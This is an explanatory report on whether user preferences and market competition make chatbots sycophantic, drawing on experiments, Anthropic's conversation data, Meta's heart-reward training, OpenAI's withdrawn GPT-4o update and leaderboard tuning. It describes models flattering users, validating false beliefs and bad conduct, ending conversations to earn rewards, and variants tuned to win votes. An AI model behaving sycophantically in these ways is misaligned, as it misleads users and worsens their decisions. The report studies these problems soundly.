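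People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default model had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so one can't compare them closely with the effects Cheng and colleagues found.

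The result for the default model suggests that firms have already gone most of the way toward the chatbot people enjoy. The experiment also shows that a firm's choice of chatbot would depend on which satisfaction score it tracked. Enjoyment or intention to return would favor the validating chatbot, while the amount users typed, which a firm might well call "engagement", would favor the challenging one. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship.

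### Ratings from real conversations

The experiments put people in artificial situations, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real use of Anthropic's Claude. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that users would come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. Claude sometimes confirmed users' stories of persecution, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

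The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't come from people rating more generously when they discuss subjects like relationships.

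Ratings were more mixed when conversations showed signs of actual harm. They were still above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a value judgment that was not their own. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes returned with regrets such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have noticed. However, the signs used to identify these last two harms often included expressions of regret, which made low ratings almost inevitable, whereas users who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to regret it.

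Disempowerment potential also covers more than sycophancy. Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, but the other two kinds of risk often involved users asking Claude to judge or decide for them. The high ratings may partly reflect a wish to hand over decisions, which a blunt chatbot could satisfy as well as a flattering one. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a less validating answer. Cheng and colleagues could test this because they randomly assigned people to chatbots, though only for one kind of conversation.

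Sharma, McCain and colleagues also checked whether a preference model favored the same kinds of answers as users. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one that an Anthropic preference model scored highest. The share of kept answers that were disempowering changed little as the number of candidates grew. The preference model thus favored such answers less than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

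### An agreeable chatbot that moved people toward the middle

The strongest evidence against the first link comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. About 1,500 people each worked through ten of 30 decision problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Many had a right answer, and most involved real money. After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer product. In others, it was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

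The ordinary version was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. For the version with the extra instruction, the gap was 59 points and the share was 77%. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favored.

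To test this, they estimated an equation for each decision:

Choice = α + β₀ · LeanUp + β₁ · Chat · LeanUp + β₂ · Chat · LeanDown + error

LeanUp and LeanDown record which way the participant leaned at first, for instance toward sending a stranger a lot of money or a little, and Chat is 1 if the participant talked to the chatbot. The difference β₁ − β₂ measures how much the chatbot widened the gap between the two groups' average choices. It was −0.113 − 0.103, or about −0.22 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so a three-minute conversation with this flattering chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimate was negative in 25 of the 30 problems. In three yes-or-no problems, random errors alone can make the groups look more alike, and using people's confidence instead of their choice for those problems shrank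 the estimate to −0.13.

The more sycophantic version left the groups about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot. So sycophancy pushed people toward their first leaning, but something else in the ordinary chatbot outweighed this effect, and Conlon and Schwardmann think it was information. People tend to overlook arguments for the side they don't favor, and 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments were for that side. On problems with a right answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

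Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later problem. A random 1% of them had one of these requests granted, which gave participants a small incentive to answer honestly. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyment, against averages of about 3.5. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These effects are small, and they run opposite to what the simplest form of the selection argument requires.

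Model quality mattered more than flattery. Participants rated conversations with GPT-5.2 as more useful than those with the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points, and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. A firm would therefore gain far more with these users by improving its model than by changing how much it flatters them.

Participants may have mildly disliked the more sycophantic version because it helped them less, rather than because it flattered them. The chatbots usually wrote about two sentences at a time, so each sentence of encouragement left less room for information. The more sycophantic version appears to have reduced errors less, while making people surer of their answers. If that explains the lower ratings, a more capable chatbot that could flatter and inform at the same time might not be marked down in the same way.

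### Whether models have become more agreeable

If users rewarded ever more agreement, and firms followed them, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending 54 models the opening messages from their experiment and counting the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The imbalance was somewhat smaller in the earliest models, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). At that pace, models would need about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Separate measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

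This test gave every model the same messages, so changes in who uses chatbots or what they ask could not affect the results. But the models ran with the experiment's instructions, while consumer apps add their own and may remember earlier conversations. The researchers also counted each model once, however many people used it, so the test couldn't detect users moving toward the more agreeable models already on sale. Counting arguments on investment problems may also miss a change in how chatbots talk about a user's marriage.

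The flat trend in the controlled test is better evidence about supply than Anthropic's feedback data, which can't separate what models offered from what users brought to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after new Claude models came out. But the rise unfolded over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden step. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. More capable models may also have drawn fewer complaints about plain errors, which would leave other conversations as a larger share of the sample.

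Still, a flat trend has two possible explanations. Perhaps users never pushed firms toward agreeableness, and some common feature of training made all models tend to agree with users. Or perhaps users did push, and firms have already reached the level users like. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest the second when they write that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point". Early models were somewhat less sycophantic, which fits a rise followed by a plateau, but a handful of old models is weak evidence.

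### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to disagree mainly because they start from different levels of agreeableness. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as agreeable as those on the market with one that disapproved of the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a similarly agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Hall and Hart's experiment, as Lee describes it, included a default model, a challenging one and a validating one.

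| Experiment | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Approves about as often as commercial models | The more agreeable version, with quality rated 9–15% higher |
| Hall and Hart, in Lee | Challenges the user | Default or validating model | The more agreeable versions, which did about equally well |
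| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to consumer products | Told to build the user's confidence | The less agreeable version, with usefulness rated about 2% higher |

Together these results suggest that satisfaction rises as a chatbot moves from criticism to ordinary agreeableness, levels off, and then dips slightly. None of the three experiments traced the whole curve, and they used different tasks and scales, so its exact shape is a guess. But all three results are compatible with users preferring about as much flattery as firms now supply.

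The subject probably matters too. People discussing a quarrel have their self-image at stake, and no later event will clearly show that they were wrong. In a tax problem with a cash prize, encouragement helps little if the answer is wrong. When participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could choose, they asked for the chatbot more often on problems with a right answer than on moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may do more harm in areas tied to identity or ego. Their average over 30 problems is therefore better evidence about chatbots used for work than about those used for consolation.

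The harm extends beyond personal matters. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 participants tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. They started from 2-4-6, told a chatbot their guess, and received further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on choosing examples. The GPT-5.1 rate was no better than the 8.4% for a chatbot told to confirm the user's guess.

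The mechanism doesn't require the user to be biased. Suppose someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. The example fits the guess because the chatbot picked it to fit. Write h for a possible rule and d₁, d₂ and so on for the examples. A careful reasoner updates by multiplying the prior probability of h by the probability of each example under h:

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h) · p(d₁ | h) · … · p(dₙ | h)

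As n grows, this calculation moves toward the truth if the examples come from the true rule, but toward the user's guess if the chatbot draws them from that guess. In the second case, the user becomes more certain without learning anything.

This experiment and the one by Conlon and Schwardmann both used abstract problems and agreeable chatbots, but the chatbots differed in what they left out. In the decision problems, more than a third of the chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning, and people did better. In the number game, users depended on the chatbot for examples that might prove them wrong, and it rarely helped them find the rule. In both experiments, warmth mattered less than content. In the number game, 11.8% of participants found the rule with a chatbot told to praise their thinking, which was no worse than with the default chatbot. In the decision problems, the balance of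 arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than flattering language did.

In the number game, 16.1% of people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Perhaps the first group quit because they got tired of finding their guesses wrong. If so, people were most likely to leave the chatbot that taught them the most. But Batista and Griffiths did not design the study to test this, and the ratings could be missing for more ordinary reasons.

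The largest gap in this evidence is how users respond to approval over time. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted at most four minutes, and those of Cheng and colleagues lasted eight rounds. Over months, users might learn to discount praise. People who use AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning after talking to the chatbot than less frequent users did, which hints at this. But that may be because easily swayed people use AI less, and regular users might come to rely on approval instead of seeing through it. Lee points out that a chatbot that challenges people might also earn their trust over a longer period. A year of thumbs ratings doesn't settle the matter, because each rating records a reaction to a conversation, not to its outcome.

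### What a preferred level of flattery changes

If users prefer a particular level of flattery, competition would not make chatbots more flattering without limit, as the crudest version of the selection argument claims. The lack of an upward trend since 2024 is also less of a problem for the first link, because firms that had reached the preferred level would have no reason to go further. The flat trend alone therefore doesn't prove that market selection is absent, since selection may already have brought chatbots to that level.

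But the level of approval users prefer isn't necessarily the level that serves them, as with the peaked satisfaction formula in the numerical example. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, an approving chatbot about as agreeable as commercial models won higher ratings but left people less willing to repair their relationships. If the market has settled near the level users prefer, that level does some harm, at least in personal conflicts.

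Competition also might not do much to keep firms at the level of sycophancy users rate highest. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic version gave arguments on the user's side about twice as large an edge as the more balanced version did, yet users rated it only about 2% less useful and 1% less enjoyable. A firm could easily miss a loss that small, or accept it in return for a gain elsewhere. A firm that overshot would face little pressure to correct itself, and its users would lose the benefit the more balanced version had given them.

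Averages can also hide variation. One person may want encouragement after a bad day and blunt criticism of a spreadsheet an hour later, and another may want validation for everything. If firms tailor each chatbot to its user, sycophancy could increase for the people who most want it while the average stays level. The severe cases in Anthropic's data made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so an average over 1,500 volunteers solving economics problems would be unlikely to reveal such a group.

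The exact point where user satisfaction peaks matters most to a firm considering making its chatbot less agreeable. The less agreeable chatbots in these three experiments differed greatly from the default, since they either disapproved of users or argued with them. None of the experiments tested a chatbot that was only slightly less agreeable, such as one that gave as many arguments against the user's leaning as for it, in the same friendly tone. Users might like such a chatbot just as much, or more if they found the extra arguments useful, and firms could then reduce sycophancy without lowering satisfaction. If users liked it less, a firm that made even this modest change could lose some of them to rivals that kept the default.

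## How user reactions become a model's trait inside a firm

Users' tastes can shape a chatbot only if a firm acts on them. A firm can use user reactions as a reward in training, use them to choose between finished versions, or tune models to win votes on public leaderboards. It can do all three with the same model, which makes it hard to tell afterwards where a trait came from.

### A heart emoji as a training reward

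Meta has published the most detailed account of the first method. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to write replies that get heart emojis from users of Meta's chatbot. Users add a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a smaller model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then used its predictions as the reward for training the Llama model.

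They chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict loyalty. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on that first day, but people who give more hearts may just like chatbots, in which case earning more hearts would not make users stay.

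Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, with the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards held fixed. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Training took one or two days. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
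|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also began ending conversations for no reason, and in one example it answered a greeting with a farewell. Users tend to give hearts when they are wrapping up, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and training reinforced goodbyes as well as warmth. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

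The heart reward also worked against safety. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model gave refusals lower scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this effect. With a fixed amount of training, giving one reward more weight reduces the influence of the others.

This experiment shows that a rare signal can change a model's personality within days. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy in the stricter sense, because the researchers measured tone and did not test whether the model gave in on facts or approved of bad behavior.

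### Head-to-head votes inside ChatGPT

OpenAI relied on user reactions too, on a much larger scale. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that relying more on users' one-click feedback and less on professional evaluators had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The change also increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump".

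According to a passage of the article that ziyunli quotes, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on a distillation of the answers people preferred. The company called this LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the model did so well with users that engineers kept using these preference signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

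Users were therefore responding to something the science and reasoning tests did not measure. It may have included flattery, clearer explanations or better everyday advice, and the Journal's sources do not distinguish among these. The size of the increase is also hard to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which extra flattery slightly lowered ratings. Perhaps the signals improved the model in many ways unrelated to flattery, or perhaps people who choose to talk to a chatbot every day differ from paid participants solving economics problems.

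### The April 2025 update

By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones into a single model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by then.

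OpenAI's engineers built many candidate models, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went on to an A/B test. None of the tests that candidates had to pass measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while checks for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI's candidates could therefore differ a good deal in how much they flattered people without any of them failing for it.

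A version that staff called HH won the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI then gave it a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some expert testers had worried more about tone and style or felt that the behavior was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, the managers who approved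 HH had good reason to expect its flattery.

OpenAI released HH anyway, citing the good results with users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

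In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That could explain why testers liked a model that the public then ridiculed. Praise that pleases people in a single answer can stop pleasing them when it comes every day, or when they see that everyone else is getting it too.

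In its later postmortem, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a plain one on the primary reward, but 3 points higher on a reward based on user reactions. If the user reward has weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

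3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

The flattering answer scores lower than the plain one when *w* is below 0.4 and higher when *w* is above 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.3 and each of three changes adds 0.05, any one change alone leaves the plain answer ahead. All three together raise *w* to 0.45, and the model starts learning to flatter. An engineer who tested each change separately would not find the problem.

The thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly described as too sycophantic. GG came out before the update that introduced the thumbs reward, so something else had already made it sycophantic, perhaps the training on head-to-head votes. OpenAI chose GG over an older version because the older one would have lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The return to GG is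 therefore also a real case of hitchhiking, because the flattery was kept along with those gains.

Rewarding Meta's model for hearts led it to end conversations early, while OpenAI's HH, which had won an A/B test on daily return, tried to prolong them. These cases fit the idea that a model takes on the quirks of whatever score its developers use, but two cases at different firms don't prove that the signal caused the difference in behavior.

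### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection might have stopped HH. The company also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback, better A/B tests, closer checks against its published rules for model behavior, and fuller announcements of small updates, including their known limitations.

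In the earlier statement, OpenAI had said it would change how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would bring the satisfaction score closer to user benefit, but long-term satisfaction is hard to use in training. Han and colleagues could predict several quick reactions from the text of a reply, but warned that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to model. A user who quits might have been put off by any of several hundred answers. A heart reaction is attached to a single message, so engineers can train on it directly, which gives firms a practical reason to keep using short-term signals even when they would prefer better ones.

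The changes OpenAI has promised would mostly add checks after training and leave user reactions in place as a reward. In December 2025, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues reported.

### Blind votes on a public leaderboard

A firm's own users aren't the only people whose reactions count. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

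P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

so a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

The votes reward style as well as substance. Arena, the site's operator, then known as LMArena, measured this with a method it calls sentiment control. A Google model labeled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of winning:

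log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of style × difference in style)

Style included formatting, length, the number of emojis and the tone label. If two models' answers differ only in cheerfulness, the second term, for style, accounts for the difference, so the first term is a closer measure of quality. With this correction, Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, moved up the ranking, while xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved down.

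Very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and enjoy the result. Arena notes that its analysis is observational, and better models might also be more cheerful, so tone may not explain all of the 64%.

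Arena's measure also ignores whether an answer agrees with the user. The labeling model was instructed to disregard the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's tone, so it would rate a cheerful correction as positive and a solemn endorsement of a bad idea as neutral. The results therefore show that voters reward warmth, but not how they respond to agreement.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that this was not the version Meta had released to the public. LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference", said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted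 answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The public version of Meta's Maverick model ranked around 32nd on LMArena, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta told journalists that it experiments with many versions and that the one it had first submitted to LMArena was optimized for chat. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

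Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The site let a few large firms test variants anonymously and publish only the score they liked. The researchers could not see the private scores, so it is an inference that Meta published its best performer. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

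To see how much a firm can gain by submitting many variants and publishing the highest score, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one of Cohere's models. Each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal benchmarks, and the company considered both strong candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, a difference due purely to luck. The highest score among many variants therefore reflects both real appeal to voters and luck. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but they give inconsistent figures for its size, so the live tests are the better guide.

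Firms can also train on what Arena's users write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena results rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A model can learn to please Arena's voters without becoming more capable in general.

The Maverick case is incomplete evidence for the second link, though, because the public got a plainer model than the one voters liked. If firms enter one model and release another, leaderboards will make the entries more flattering but not the products. Ordinary users are affected only when a firm releases the winning model or carries its style into the next one. Firms do care about the ranking. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes Altman telling OpenAI's staff in December 2025 that "we should be at the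 top of things like LM arena".

### Where sycophancy enters training

Many researchers assume that training on human preferences makes models sycophantic, as did most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) presents evidence against this. The paper examines SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Every copy was given three tests: SycEval for factual rebuttals, ELEPHANT for social validation, and the Perez test, which measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has just stated, so 50% is neutral.

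The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage. Preference training here means adjusting a model toward the preferred answer in each pair of answers.

| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
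| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test, came from a final stage that uses no one's preferences and rewards answers a program can check.

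Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In each model family, the four most sycophantic datasets were fine-tuning sets. The researchers conclude that developers' choices of data may matter more than people's preferences.

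The averages hide some changes. Preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to validate people whom Reddit voters had condemned (88% of cases, up from 74%) but less likely to accept their framing of the story. Validation fell in the other two models. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so the training did push toward sycophancy, as expected, but only weakly.

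The evidence has important limits. The models are small, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so the preferences may have come from those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and report a preliminary check, in which a dataset of human preferences scored lower than the other data. Their models also learned from fixed datasets, so the results don't show what happens when a firm trains on live reactions from millions of users, as OpenAI did.

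### Choosing a trait that preference training did not create

Even if Yang and colleagues are right about large commercial models too, users could still select for sycophancy, because selection requires versions that differ, whatever the cause. If one fine-tuning dataset makes a candidate a little more flattering than the others, and users prefer that candidate in an A/B test, the firm will ship it and build on it, even if the engineers who chose the dataset never looked at a preference rating. The next candidates start from a more flattering model, as in the example of a firm that repeatedly picks the best of ten.

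Data from Meta suggest that finished versions of a chatbot differ in how much users like them even without training for it, and that a firm can measure this before release. Han and colleagues took ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly on heart reactions, and used their reward model to score the versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live A/B tests. Han and colleagues proposed using the score to block any version that would earn fewer hearts. They recommended combining it with checks on factual accuracy and helpfulness, because the score by itself mainly captures positive tone. A firm that used the score alone would therefore favor more cheerful versions at every release.

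Market selection probably doesn't explain why chatbots are sycophantic in the first place. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user, which fits a shared origin in pretraining and fine-tuning better than it fits dozens of separate A/B tests. Selection by users could still explain why some versions survive and why the trait is slow to disappear. Developers might reduce sycophancy early in training, but the less flattering candidate could then lose the A/B test.

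It is harder to say how often this happens. A direct test would measure how sycophantic every candidate for one release was and check whether users favored the more sycophantic ones. OpenAI had what it needed for this in April 2025, but its postmortem and the Times report compare HH with its rivals on popularity, not sycophancy. GG was sycophantic too, so the losing candidates may have flattered users nearly as much as HH did. In that case, HH won for some other reason, and the A/B test failed to catch its sycophancy but did not select for it.

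## What happens to a firm that makes its model less agreeable

The third link in the argument predicts that a firm that trains flattery out of its model will lose users to rivals that don't. OpenAI nearly tested this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model that validated users less. Users protested, growth slowed, and three months later OpenAI released a warmer version. But several other things changed at the same time. There is good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought the new model was failing to win people over, but much weaker evidence that its tone drove users away.

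### A plainer model and a revolt

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI had trained it not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The company acknowledged that such reductions sometimes lower user satisfaction, but said that GPT-5 had improved in other ways.

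OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT at the same time, with no notice. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. Altman soon promised to bring the model back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. He wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", in a message that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. By August 12 every paying user could select GPT-4o again. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying that summer, according to figures in BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December*, so most users could not switch back from GPT-5.

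Users protested about more than GPT-5's tone. Some had lost a model that their work depended on. GPT-5 also came with an automatic switcher that sent each question to a faster or a more careful model. The switcher broke at launch, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (Information Age, *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash*, 2025). Users also complained of shorter answers, slower replies and tighter limits on prompts, and some suspected cost-cutting (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’*, 2025). Some subscribers canceled (Ticong, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, 2025), but they may have done so for any of these reasons, not just the change in tone.

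People can also miss a chatbot's voice whether or not it flattered them. On August 2, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models, Platformer reports. They mourned the models' voice and its influence on their lives. Some of the anger at OpenAI may also have come from losing a familiar model, and if so, switching to a different but equally flattering one would have caused some anger too.

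In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman tells reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with the models, meaning one-sided attachments like those fans form with celebrities. He also says that revenue from OpenAI's API, which developers use to build products on its models, roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. Some of that increase probably came from developers trying something new, but it shows that a release can upset some of a firm's customers while attracting others.

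### Code Orange and a warmer model

OpenAI's managers still took the problem seriously. In October, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the most direct evidence for the third link, because Turley raised the less validating model and the threat from rivals together.

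GPT-5.1 followed on November 12, 97 days after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) calls it "warmer by default" and explains that users had asked for AI that is enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. In one of its sample comparisons, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people probably didn't, because we overestimate how much others notice our mishaps. GPT-5.1 answers that they didn't, and adds that any colleagues who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on. The warmer answer is also more confident, although neither model knows anything about these colleagues. OpenAI picked the example to show the new tone, and one example can't establish that GPT-5.1 was more sycophantic in general.

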